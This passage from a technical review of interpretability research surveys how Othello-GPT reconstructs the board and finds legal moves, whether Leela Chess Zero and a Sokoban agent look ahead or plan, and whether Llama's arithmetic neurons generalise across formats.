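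A probe's accuracy means little unless we know how much of the board is easy to guess. Garg compared the probes with a program that guessed the board from when each square was played and by whom, without calculating flips. The program got about 81% of squares right, while the later linear probe, which used "mine" and "theirs" labels, got 99%. A linear probe for black and white got only 74%, less than a similar program without flips, so its score was not evidence that the network calculates flips.

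The board representation also seems to exist in only one linear form. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, took the activations after layer 5, removed the directions their probes used, and trained new probes on what was left. Accuracy fell from 99.4% to 33%, which is chance for three possible states.

The 192 directions, one for each combination of square and state, are related to one another. Lee and colleagues could closely reconstruct them from one set of vectors for the squares and another for the three states. About 60% of each square's nearest neighbours among the vectors for the squares were also its neighbours on the board, far more than in two control tests. Lee and colleagues don't claim that the network itself uses this structure.

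These results divide the network's work into two stages, reconstructing the board from the moves and then finding the legal moves on that board. An accurate board doesn't show how the network computed it, just as correct sums don't show how a network adds.

### Reconstructing the board with faulty rules

In July 2024, a team in a research training programme run by Nanda published an interim report on how Othello-GPT carries out both stages. The easier part of the first stage is telling which squares are filled. A filled square never becomes empty again, so the network only has to detect whether a move to that square appeared earlier in the list.

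*How OthelloGPT computes that cells are blank*, a note that accompanied the report, describes how layer 0 identifies blank squares. Each playable square has its own neuron that fires when a player has just moved there. Attention heads carry this information forward to later moves. One head attends to the previous move, another to the move two back, and others to all the earlier moves of one player. The note traces the first two heads in detail and gives only general evidence for the rest.

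Working out who owns each disc is harder, because it depends on flips. A second note, *How OthelloGPT computes if a cell is mine or yours*, traces one rule through layers 0 and 1. A4 is on the edge of the board, and B4, C4 and D4 lie in a line leading away from it. The rule is:

*If a player has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are not blank, push B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".*

The rule is often right, because a disc on A4 can flip discs along this line. They then belong to the player who has just moved, who is the opponent of the player to move next. The rule works as follows:

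1. The neuron in layer 0 that detects a move on A4 fires, and helps to activate neuron 421 in layer 1.
2. If nobody has played on B4 yet, another neuron in layer 0 fires and blocks neuron 421. Three attention heads supply the information about B4.
3. If nothing blocks it, neuron 421 pushes all three squares towards "theirs".

The note doesn't trace how the network checks C4, but the neuron also didn't activate in the one test game where C4 was blank.

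The rule is faulty because it checks only that B4 and C4 are filled, not who owns them. A disc on A4 might flip discs along the edge or a diagonal instead and leave this line unchanged. In 13 of 50 test games, at least one of B4 and C4 did not become "theirs" after a move on A4. In six of these games, B4 or C4 was blank, and neuron 421 correctly did not fire. In the other seven, at least one of the two squares was "mine", and the neuron fired anyway.

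Later layers corrected the mistakes. In one game, the probe read C4 as "theirs" after layer 1, was uncertain after layer 2, and read it correctly as "mine" after layer 3. In all seven games, the affected squares were right by layer 4. The report describes similar changes of state across many moves and games, as we would expect if the network adds up many rules that are usually but not always right.

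This rule is the report's clearest example of a heuristic, because it can be wrong and other rules must then outweigh it. It is only one example, and in the case the note traces most closely, it accounted for 20% to 25% of the change in C4 between layers 0 and 1. The note leaves it to future work to check whether the rest of the board representation comes from similar rules.

### Detecting legal moves

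The evidence for the second stage covers much more of the network. In the report, a board pattern is an empty square followed by a straight line of the opponent's discs and then one of the player's own, which makes a move to the empty square legal. A corner square has 18 patterns, because the player's own disc can be two to seven squares away in each of three directions. The whole board has 1,036 patterns.

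The team treated each MLP neuron as a detector that is on when its activity exceeds a threshold, and compared it with groups of patterns that all make the same move legal. They scored each neuron with F1, which combines the share of its detections that are correct with the share of real cases it detects, and equals 1 only with no false alarms or misses. Across 60,000 positions, 610 neurons in the second half of the network had an F1 above 0.99.

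The neurons in layers 4 to 6 that reached this level covered 75.2% of the 1,036 patterns. Lowering the threshold to 0.9 raised coverage to 90.6%. These matches are far more precise than the labels in the arithmetic study of Llama3-8B, where a neuron could match a rule with a score of 0.6.

The team then switched off these neurons one at a time. In layers 3 to 6, this lowered the probability of the move that a neuron's patterns make legal by an average of 1.5%, and raised that of other squares by an average of 0.03%. The neurons thus promote the right move, but each has a small effect. In layer 7, switching off a pattern neuron instead raised the probability of its move by an average of 15%. The team suggests that these neurons even out the final probabilities. Because the training games consisted of random legal moves, the best prediction gives every legal move the same probability, so the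 network has to lower the probability of any move that earlier layers promoted too strongly.

Other neurons, which the report calls clock neurons, respond mostly to the number of moves played so far. They can't identify a legal move, but they can make some moves more or less likely. For example, a corner can't be legal in the first few moves, because the game starts in the centre and each new disc must touch an existing one. The team had not worked out how the network uses these neurons.

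The network also seems to favour squares next to a disc, even when a move there would be illegal. This is another plausible heuristic, since every legal move is next to a disc.

The team's best guess was that Othello-GPT is a bag of independent heuristics, though they could not rule out that it also contains a compact algorithm. I think the rule about A4 supports this guess better than the pattern neurons do, because the A4 rule gives wrong answers. If one of the patterns is present, the move is certainly legal, so a neuron that detects it perfectly applies part of the exact rule. The rules of Othello also generate the whole list of patterns, so together the pattern checks could be an algorithm that runs in parallel, like the carry checks in addition.

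### Testing more of the neurons

Singh and colleagues, who included two members of the 2024 team, automated the search for rules. For every neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activity from the answers to up to four yes-or-no questions about the board, the last move and the discs it flipped. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with their trees' predictions, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their averages.

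A more targeted experiment tested whether the rules identify what particular neurons do. For each of the 60 playable squares, Singh and colleagues chose two patterns that make a move there legal, such as one along a diagonal and one along a row. They switched off the neurons whose trees responded to the first pattern, then compared positions with only the first pattern to positions with only the second. The table shows how switching off these neurons affected the probability of the move.

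| Effect on the legal move | Pattern the neurons should detect | Other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability, all 60 squares | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Probability fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% of cases |
| The same, without the 12 playable squares nearest the centre | 7.7% of cases | 0.8% of cases |

The labels clearly have some predictive value, since the effects are larger for the pattern they name. But in more than 90% of cases, the network still gave the move at least 1% of its original probability. Singh and colleagues conclude that they are missing other mechanisms, and that the network combines neurons that follow rules with more distributed computation.

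Part of the gap may exist because the trees are too small. A pattern with three opposing discs involves five squares, including the empty one and the player's own disc, and four questions can't check all five. A larger tree might describe some of the remaining neurons well.

Another part of the computation may not fit rules for single neurons. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, Maar (2025) defined rules by the direction of a flip, the number of discs to flip and the disc at the end of the line, and looked for them in the network's activity. Singh and colleagues describe Maar's findings as circuits that carry changes of ownership from one move to the next, and say that these circuits are not rule-based in the sense Singh and colleagues use. This is mild evidence that not every neuron can be given a simple label, particularly in the stage that reconstructs the board.

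### Eight layers for sixty moves

The most interesting objection to the 2024 report is that a transformer may be unable to learn the tidy alternative, which is to reconstruct the board as a person would, by replaying the moves in order and using the board after each move to decide which discs the next one flips. A game can last 60 moves, but Othello-GPT has only eight layers in which to carry out these successive steps.

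The network can't avoid this by reusing the boards it has already computed. Suppose it finishes the board for move 29 at layer 5. It would need that board to compute which discs move 30 flips, but layer 5 at move 30 can read only what layer 4 and earlier produced at previous moves. The finished board becomes available at layer 6, when the board for move 30 should already be complete.

A commenter on the report therefore argued that the network can't contain a separate part that calculates all the flips, because that part would need its own past results as inputs. The network has to work with partly computed boards, which for Othello-GPT seems to mean making guesses that are probably right. Another participant, who had also tried to think of the best method for a network of this shape, agreed that a bag of heuristics was very reasonable.

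The rule about A4 fits this argument well. Neuron 421 is in layer 1, where the network already has information about which squares are filled but has not yet computed who owns them. The neuron uses this information, and later layers make the corrections. If the argument is right, the heuristics in Othello-GPT show how a shallow network has to handle a long chain of flips, and are weak evidence that networks tend to learn heuristics when a compact algorithm is possible.

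Giving a network the current board instead of the moves could test this. The network would no longer need to reconstruct the board, so if it still learned crude rules, the limit on depth could not be the reason. A participant in the discussion guessed that such a network would learn an exact method.

Later work supports one part of the argument, that the network stores information at one move for use at later ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained an Othello network and split the training signal into the part that comes from the next move and the part that comes back from later moves. The signal from later moves helped the network represent squares that had no effect on which moves were legal next, and blocking it weakened the board representation. This shows why a network trained to predict one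 move would keep track of the whole board, but it doesn't show whether the network updates the board with heuristics.

### Whether the network is too large

The 2024 team themselves raised the further objection that Othello-GPT may be much too large for its task, which would give it room to memorise thousands of special rules. A network of the same size can learn chess, which has vastly more possible games. A smaller network might have to find a more compact solution.

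Network size does not seem to explain the board representation. In *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023) found a linear representation of the board even in a network with one layer and one attention head, although it was stronger in deeper networks. Larger models have one too. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, on the game and found that they learned the board layout and represented it in similar ways.

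Neither result answers the objection about rules, because two networks can represent the same board but compute it by different rules. Answering it would require comparing the rules themselves in networks of several sizes, as the 2024 team proposed. Another suggestion was to train a narrower, deeper network on less data and see whether it groks, replacing its collection of rules with a general method as the modular addition network replaced its memorised sums.

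### How much of the board the network relies on

Training a network only to predict legal moves does not directly require it to distinguish between boards that allow the same moves. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether Othello networks distinguish between such boards when they learn a new task. They randomly labelled each board 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and checked how it labelled other games. A network that relies on the board should give the same label to any two move sequences that lead to the same position, and should often give different labels to different positions.

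When generalising, the networks tended instead to treat different boards as alike if they allowed the same legal next moves. Vafa and colleagues take this as a sign that the networks learned heuristics that serve the original task but don't carry over to new ones.

This is consistent with the accurate probes, which show that the network's state also contains the rest of the board. The further training shows which part of that information the network uses most readily. Rofin and colleagues found a related difference using probes. Their network less accurately represented squares that did not affect the next legal moves.

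The board representation also seems to be more general than the rules of one game. *MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) trained networks on pairs of games with different rules. In one variant, a move flips only the two outermost discs in a flanked line, and in another it removes the flanked discs from the board. Directions that probes found for one game could edit the board in the other almost as well as that game's own directions. The networks shared a board representation across games, with differences mainly where the rules conflicted. This fits rules that read from and write to the same board better than a collection of unrelated rules for each game, which would not need a shared board.

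Mistakes could provide a more direct test of the heuristics view. The 2024 team suggested that Othello-GPT's rare errors come from unusual positions that its rules don't handle well. Cao and colleagues added up the probability that the network gives to illegal moves, which is a stricter measure than whether its top choice is legal. The total rose during the game and averaged 7.1% by move 58. They also sorted the errors by which part of the legal-move rule was broken, but didn't trace them to particular neurons. As with errors on longer sums, either heuristics or a noisy algorithm could explain the rise. If faulty rules cause the errors, switching off neuron 421 should prevent some of the mistakes that follow a move on A4 when B4 or C4 is "mine".

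## Whether chess and Sokoban networks look ahead

A network that predicts legal moves in Othello only needs to represent the current board. Choosing a good move in chess, or in the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, is harder because a move's value can depend on what happens several moves later. A network could work through future moves, or it could rely on rules about what good positions look like.

Researchers say a network does look-ahead if it represents future moves along one line of play and uses them to choose its next move. Search also involves comparing several lines.

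### Chess puzzles as a narrow task

A chess puzzle is a position with just one winning move, whereas most chess positions allow several reasonable moves. Puzzles therefore turn chess into a narrow task with a single right answer to check. The website Lichess publishes millions of them, each with its principal variation, the best sequence of moves for both sides, so researchers know which future moves to look for inside a network.

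In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. If each player's turn counts as one move, the first and second moves land on g6 and the third lands on h4.

In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues used such puzzles to study Leela Chess Zero, the strongest chess engine built around a neural network. The engine normally runs a search program that tries out many continuations and runs the network on each position. They left out the search program and studied only the policy network, which gives every legal move a probability in a single pass. Even without search, the network has a rating above 2600 on Lichess.

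The policy network is a transformer with 15 layers, 24 attention heads per layer and about 109 million parameters. It treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so every square has its own residual stream. A move's logit depends only on the final states of the squares the piece leaves and lands on. Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network might also store information about future moves on the squares involved.

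They started with 900,000 puzzles and discarded those that a smaller, weaker version of Leela could solve, since simple rules might be enough to solve them. They also discarded those that the full network got wrong. This left about 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%.

### Three lines of evidence

The first experiment used activation patching. For each puzzle, the researchers made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece. They chose changes that greatly affected Leela's preferred move but barely affected the weaker network's. They then copied Leela's activations from the altered position into its run on the original, one square at one layer at a time.

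In the middle layers, the landing square of the third move was unusually important. Patching it at layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct move, ln(p / (1 − p)), by an average of 1.88, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the landing squares of the first and third moves, the largest effect of any square in each puzzle averaged only 0.55. The opponent's reply did not stand out in the same way, and the researchers are unsure why.

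The second experiment traced how this information reaches the first move. In head 12 of layer 12 (L12H12), the landing square of the first move often attends strongly to that of the third. The strength of this link is one of the head's 4,096 attention weights, one for each ordered pair of squares. Setting that weight to zero lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting all the other 4,095 weights to zero had a much smaller effect. In most puzzles, though, removing the link lowered the log odds by less than 1.5, so the network must have other ways to choose the right move.

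Jenner and colleagues also found 78 heads whose attention follows the possible moves of a knight, bishop or rook. Blocking attention to the third move's landing square in the heads for the piece making that move lowered the log odds by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles tested. Doing the same in heads for other pieces had little effect. These heads therefore seem to help work out what a piece could do after it reaches its future square.

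For the third line of evidence, the researchers trained a probe to predict the third move's landing square. The probe compares the state of the first move's landing square with the state of every square on the board. After layer 12 it was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random parameters.

### Longer sequences and second lines

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found that patching the landing square of the fifth move also affected Leela's choice in most types of longer puzzle. Probes could predict the seventh move's square too, but with low accuracy.

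Cruz sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. L12H12 mattered most when the first two moves landed on the same square, as when the opponent captures a sacrificed piece. When the first three moves landed on three different squares, patching any single head had little effect. This limits the original result, because Jenner and colleagues' filtering had raised the proportion of puzzles whose first two moves land on the same square from 47% to 83%. Their averages therefore mostly describe the case in which L12H12 matters most.

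Yet L12H12 also responded when the same arrangement came later in a sequence, for instance at moves three, four and five. This suggests a mechanism that works at several distances, though only for certain kinds of sequence.

Cruz looked for search in 609 puzzles where Leela gave two first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third-move square of one line often raised the probability of the other line's first move. Leela therefore seems to evaluate two lines at once in some positions, a possibility that Jenner and colleagues had not tested.

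### Memorised patterns that span several moves

A commenter on Jenner's blog post about *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* proposed another explanation. Leela may have learned that a knight move to g6 is often good when Black's king is on h8, White controls g8 and a rook can reach the h-file. With more training, it could learn exceptions, such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4. A network that recognises this pattern also needs information about h4, so patching that square would damage its answer even if the network never works through the moves.

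The commenter argued that the two explanations differ in how the network obtains the information, which the experiments can't show. Look-ahead should work on combinations the network has never seen, whereas memorised patterns shouldn't. One could test this by training a network to choose the right moves in a certain kind of mating combination, while leaving that kind out of the data used to train it to judge who is winning. If the network follows its own predicted moves and judges the final position, it should still recognise the win.

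Jenner replied that there is a continuous range between the two. A network could learn a pattern for one set of squares, for its mirror image, for all rook checkmates, or for trapped queens as well as kings. He placed Leela somewhere in the middle, mainly because the same attention heads work in a wide variety of positions.

The commenter later tried a simpler test on 1,895 composed chess problems, each with one winning move. Leela chose the right first move in just over half of them. Leela also produces a separate estimate of the winning chances, which should have been high if it had calculated the win. For the forced checkmates, this estimate averaged about 40% when Leela chose the right move and about 30% when it didn't. Jenner thought many of these problems were so hard that Leela had found the first move partly by luck. The result is therefore better evidence about the limits of look-ahead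 than about whether Leela looks ahead in the easier puzzles.

Cruz also could not rule out sophisticated pattern matching. Jenner acknowledged that the mechanisms seemed much less common in random positions, and that much of Leela's strength comes from good decisions in ordinary positions. The experiments support look-ahead in the limited sense that information tied to future moves affects the present choice, but they don't show that Leela has a general procedure for calculating ahead.

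### Following Leela's choice through the layers

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that Leela solved, so they could not see what happens to look-ahead when the network chooses the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) examined such cases by adapting the logit lens.

The usual logit lens doesn't work on Leela because the network rescales its residual stream after every attention and MLP step. To read a given layer, Sandmann and colleagues switched off the output of all later steps but kept the rescaling, then passed the states of all 64 squares to the part of the network that chooses a move. This gave them a complete chess player for every layer.

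They entered these players in a tournament and calculated their Elo ratings, the standard scale of chess strength. The table gives selected results when each player always chose its most likely move.

| Where the researchers read out the move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Input, before any layer | 351 |
| Layer 0 | 609 |
| Layer 5 | 993 |
| Layer 10 | 1082 |
| Layer 11 | 1117 |
| Layer 12 | 1356 |
| Layer 13 | 1670 |
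| Full network | 2268 |

Strength rose quickly up to layer 5, changed little until about layer 10, and then rose sharply. Until the last few layers, the network's ranking of the moves had almost nothing in common with its final ranking, so it was not simply becoming more confident in an early choice.

Sandmann and colleagues use the term "forgotten puzzles" for those in which a middle layer favored the correct move but the full network did not. Using filters like those of the original study, they collected 8,648 forgotten puzzles and 23,601 solved ones. For the forgotten puzzles, they also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier correct moves had been made, so that Leela could continue the winning line even though it had not found the first move.

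### Look-ahead in the forgotten puzzles

One possible explanation was that look-ahead had failed in these positions. Sandmann and colleagues repeated the three earlier experiments and found much the same patterns as in solved puzzles:

- Patching the third move's landing square again had an unusually large effect in the middle and later layers.
- Cutting the single link in L12H12 lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of forgotten puzzles. In 61.6% of them, it had a larger effect than removing all the head's other attention weights.
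- Probes found the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles.

In one forgotten puzzle, a checkmate in two, the full network gave the correct move a probability of only 5.8%. Cutting the link reduced this to 1.0%, so look-ahead was still raising the correct move's probability even though the network rated another move higher.

Some middle layers may find the correct move for cruder reasons than look-ahead. Early layers favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct moves in the forgotten puzzles are captures. Because the many layers favour different moves, one might also rank the correct move first by chance. To address this, the researchers looked at puzzles where patching had shown signs of look-ahead and layer 13 ranked the correct move first. Cutting the L12H12 link removed that move from first place in 29.9% of them. The layer's top move therefore depended on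 the link in a substantial minority of these puzzles, while in the rest other routes or simpler preferences were enough.

In 63.4% of forgotten puzzles, the correct move still ranked first after the last attention step, so the final MLP must have changed the choice.

### A preference for safe play

The forgotten solutions tend to be risky-looking moves. Of the 8,648 puzzles, 87.3% involve a sacrifice, and in 68.3% the network chose a quiet move instead. The 87.3% is partly due to the filters, which favour sacrifices. But in a general set of 10,000 puzzles, sacrifices were still much more common among forgotten puzzles (57%) than among solved ones (26%).

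Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers prefer safe play. To measure this, they used formulas that the chess program Stockfish 8 applies to judge features such as king safety and threats. For each layer, they calculated

preference = Σ (probability of a move) × (change in the feature after that move)

Suppose a layer gives 70% probability to a move that lowers king safety by 20 points and 30% to one that raises it by 10. Its preference for king safety is 0.7 × (−20) + 0.3 × 10, or −11. Early and middle layers put more weight on attacking moves, while later layers increasingly favour moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats.

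The researchers then pushed the network's state against these safe preferences. The best intervention made the network less sensitive to the opponent's threats at layer 13. In the general set, it raised the share of solved puzzles from 88.6% to 92.4%. At the best strength, the network solved 519 puzzles it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved. The same intervention recovered 71.7% of the 8,648 forgotten puzzles, which the researchers had not used to choose it. Random pushes helped far less.

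These results support the idea that a preference for safety overrides correct solutions. But aggressive moves often solve puzzles, so pushing the network towards aggression should help even when no correct solution was overridden. With the intervention, the network also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had solved before. The recovery rate therefore probably overstates how often the intervention restores an overridden solution.

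The training objective doesn't explain the mistakes. Leela learns to imitate the results of its search program, so the researchers ran that program on the forgotten puzzles. It devoted an average of 93.1% of its effort to the correct move and ranked it first in 99.4% of cases. In 77.5% of the puzzles, layer 13 matched this training target more closely than the full network did. Yet the final layer improves Leela's play overall, raising its rating from 1670 to 2268 Elo. A preference for safety may help in most games but hurt in these rare positions.

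Finding an algorithm in a network doesn't show that the algorithm decides the output. If researchers disable part of a mechanism and the correct answer becomes less probable, they still don't know how often that mechanism overrides others. They also need to examine cases where the mechanism's answer differs from the network's. A wrong output also doesn't prove that the network failed to compute the right answer.

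Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks, but ran the steering and look-ahead experiments on only one. They did not work out how the final layers implement the preference for safety.

A case from a newer Leela network looks similar. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, broke the network's attention and MLPs into simpler features. In one position, moving the queen to h7 gives immediate checkmate, but the network gave this move 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Lin and colleagues traced this preference to features that gave too much weight to defence involving the pawn on g2. This single detailed example doesn't establish how common the problem is.

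### A chess network with a skill setting

Leela's play improves as the calculation passes through the layers. Litman (September 2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, examined the related question of where the computation happens when the same network plays at different strengths.

The study used Maia-3, which imitates human players and takes an Elo rating as part of its input. Changing the rating changes how well the model plays without changing its parameters. Litman tested a version with 23 million parameters and eight layers with 16 attention heads each.

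Litman removed each of the 128 heads in turn and measured how much the logit of a chosen move changed. The causal centre of mass is the average layer number, weighted by these changes:

centre = Σ (layer × effect) / Σ effect

For example, if removing heads in layer 2 has a total effect of 3 and removing heads in layer 6 has a total effect of 1, the centre is (2 × 3 + 6 × 1) / 4, or layer 3.

The main test used forks, in which one piece attacks the king and queen at once. Litman raised the rating from 700 to 2500 in 18 steps and kept only positions where Maia-3 ranked the fork first at every rating.

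| Piece making the fork | Positions | Shift towards deeper layers |
|---|---|---|
| Pawn | 261 | 0.519 layers |
| Bishop | 243 | 0.547 layers |
| Knight | 368 | 0.880 layers |
| Rook | 238 | 0.522 layers |

The centre moved deeper at every step for all four pieces. One head in layer 2 contributed about the same amount at every rating, while two heads in layers 5 and 7 contributed four to eight times as much to knight forks at 2500 as at 700. At 2500, these two heads accounted for about 30% of the total effect. The layer 5 head attends in the pattern of a knight's moves, so Litman suggests that the network uses more specialised heads at higher ratings, in addition to a basic one.

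The results don't show that Maia-3 looks further ahead at higher ratings. Even blunders shifted by 0.209 to 0.318 layers, although they became less likely as the rating rose. Litman also measured how much further a puzzle's winning move shifted than the network's best other move. The extra shift was 0.154 layers for checkmate in one, 0.098 for checkmate in two and 0.115 for checkmate in three, with overlapping margins of error. If the deeper layers were mainly calculating further ahead, we would expect longer checkmates to shift more.

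The study shows that a circuit's location can depend on the network's settings. A researcher who mapped Maia-3's circuit for knight forks only at a rating of 700 would underestimate the heads that matter most at 2500.

### Reading a plan in Sokoban

In Sokoban, a player moves around a grid and pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push may make a level impossible to solve. A level can have several solutions, but a short program can check whether all the boxes have reached targets.

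In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that had learned Sokoban by trial and error, without a built-in planning program or a separate model for predicting the effects of its moves. Its network runs through its three layers three times before each action. It also keeps a memory between actions, so it can continue an unfinished plan at the next step, whereas Leela has to finish its work in a single pass.

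Bush and colleagues require a planning agent to form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and use them to choose its actions.

For the first condition, they trained linear probes to predict, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next enter it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Either answer could be "never". These probes did far better than probes given only the board. When drawn as arrows, their predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets.

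The agent's plans developed over time. In the researchers' examples, routes grew forwards from boxes and backwards from targets, several at once. Some changed when the first route was blocked or a different target suited a box better. The evidence that the agent evaluates its plans is weaker than the rest because it comes mainly from such examples. In 1,000 levels, however, the researchers made the agent wait for five steps before moving, and the probes' predictions of its later behaviour improved during the wait. This fits with the agent continuing to refine its plan.

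To test whether the plans affect behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a long route and a short one, which the agent normally takes. They added the probe's direction for "never" to squares on the short route, and the direction for the desired move to the start of the long one. The table shows how often the agent then solved the level by the long route, and how often it did so after interventions that used random probes.

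| Layer changed | Agent's own route | Random comparison | Route for a box | Random comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Second | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Third | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random comparisons varied widely, but the trained probes did much better in every layer. After the interventions, the decoded plans also changed to follow the long route. The agent's internal prediction of what it will do therefore affects what it does.

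### How the network builds and drops a plan

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Each layer has 32 channels, and each channel holds one number for every square. The researchers could read the plan from these channels without a probe.

For example, high activity on a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box to the right when it reaches that square. Of the 96 channels, 59 hold parts of a route for a box or the agent, and the researchers call them path channels. The network builds a route by applying small grids of weights, called kernels, in the same way at every square:

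1. Kernels that read the board start short pieces of route beside boxes, the agent and targets.
2. Other kernels extend each piece by one square at a time, forwards from a box or backwards from a target. Those that continue in a straight line have larger weights than those that turn, so the network prefers to turn only when it can't go straight on.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative activity, which stops a route from growing through them. Targets also stop it from growing too far.
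4. If a route reaches a dead end, the same kernels carry the negative activity back along it. This erases the last part of the route and lets another one develop.
5. If two directions compete on the same square, their channels suppress each other until the stronger one wins.
6. Further channels read the next action from the plan at the agent's square and pass it to the output.

Some path channels store moves for later. Suppose two boxes have to cross the same square, the first going right and the second going down. A long-term channel can hold "down" until the first box has passed, and the network then transfers it to a short-term channel.

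Several interventions support this account. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier steps reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the memory of the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing the memory of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%, so the difference doesn't come just from the number of channels.

Changing the activity of channels for box movements made the agent switch to an action the researchers had chosen in 86.3% of tests, compared with 82.5% for an earlier probe. For the agent's own movements, the figures were 53.2% and 20.7%. The researchers say these figures are lower partly because the channels for the agent's movements only matter when it isn't pushing a box. In a level with two equally good routes, removing the connections between the "down" and "right" channels left both routes active, as expected from step 5.

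On this account, the agent usually takes short routes because their pieces meet first. Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the path channels store the length or cost of each route, even though training penalised every extra step. They used their knowledge of how the network selects a route to make the agent choose the longer of two.

This is stronger evidence for an algorithm than the Leela experiments provide, because it describes how the network produces the plan as well as where information about future moves appears. Each kernel follows a simple local rule that could be called a heuristic, but a small set of these rules, repeated across the board, generates whole routes. The description is partial, since the researchers could not label 21 of the channels, but they found the main kernels and the competition between directions in four other networks trained from different starting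 points.

They also tested the rules on a 40 × 40 grid. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 grids, but its kernels can work on a grid of any size. When the researchers multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, the network could keep longer routes stable, and it solved a level on the larger grid.

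## Whether findings carry over to other prompts, tasks and models

Sceptics predict that tidy findings will often fail outside the cases studied. Recent experiments test this by rewording the question, comparing questions within a task, comparing tasks, and changing the model.

### The same sum in symbols, words and code

Nikankin and colleagues found their heuristic neurons using bare prompts such as "226 - 68 =". In July 2026, *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* tested whether the same neurons work when the problem appears as Python code or as a short story, using three Llama 3 models with about one, three and eight billion parameters.

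The format of a problem strongly affects these models' accuracy. Out of 2,520 multiplications, Llama-3-8B got 75.4% right in symbols, 96.9% in code and 65.3% as word problems. For the smallest model, the figures were 21.0%, 73.3% and 48.2%. Yet within each model, the answer became readable at the same depth in every format. In Llama-3-8B, layer 19 was the first at which probes identified the answer more than half the time.

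For each format, the researchers ranked the neurons from layer 16 onwards by how much patching them affected the answer. They then took the top neurons from each of the three lists and measured the overlap as the share of these neurons that appeared in all three. The overlap was highest when they took about 50 to 100 neurons per layer from each list, and fell when they took more. Large random samples would overlap more as they grew, so the peak suggests that the formats share a core of important neurons, and that neurons further down the lists are more format-specific.

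Two ablation tests support this. In the first, the researchers fixed every late MLP neuron outside the shared set at its average value. Keeping roughly 100 to 500 shared neurons per layer restored nearly all of the lost performance on addition and subtraction, while multiplication and division recovered more gradually. In the second, they removed only the shared neurons. Performance fell quickly, whereas removing the same number of random neurons had little effect.

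The researchers then tried to correct errors on problems that a model solved as code or as a word problem but got wrong in symbols. They copied the shared neurons' activity at the last position from the successful run into the failed one. With about 50 neurons per layer, this corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80% to 85% of those in multiplication. For division, copying from word problems corrected about 90%, but copying from code gave less consistent results. Copying the activity of random neurons corrected almost no errors.

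The researchers conclude that most failures come from the wrong activity in a shared circuit rather than from a different circuit. The repairs are weaker evidence for this than the percentages make them seem. The successful run has already computed the answer, and these neurons push towards it, so copying their activity into the failed run may just supply the finished answer. The repairs show that the neurons have the same effect in both formats, but they don't show what went wrong earlier in the failed run.

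The heuristic labels partly carried over. For addition, subtraction and multiplication, at least 94% of the shared neurons matched some heuristic in every format. But a neuron can match several kinds of heuristic, and on average only 30.6% matched exactly the same kinds in all three formats. The share was highest for addition, at 53.9%.

### How the numbers reach the last position

An earlier study seems to point the other way. Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025), in *All for One*, looked for the least computation that Llama-3-8B needs to add three numbers. They restricted the model in three stages:

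1. In the first 15 of its 32 layers, no token receives information about the particular numbers elsewhere in the prompt. For the token "42", for example, the researchers replaced the state with its average over many prompts that had 42 in the same place and different numbers elsewhere. This keeps whatever the model works out about 42 itself and about the kind of question.
2. In the next two layers, the last token can attend to all the others.
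3. In the remaining layers, the last token finishes the calculation alone, apart from access to a marker at the start of the text.

The restricted model still solved 99.5% of the three-number additions that the full model got right. Llama therefore doesn't need to add the first two numbers at an earlier position and pass their sum along.

The same restrictions worked less well on other expressions. The model kept 85.4% of its correct answers when adding two numbers and 71.0% when multiplying them. Llama-3.1-8B kept only 50.3% when multiplying. According to *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, the restricted model failed on word problems and code.

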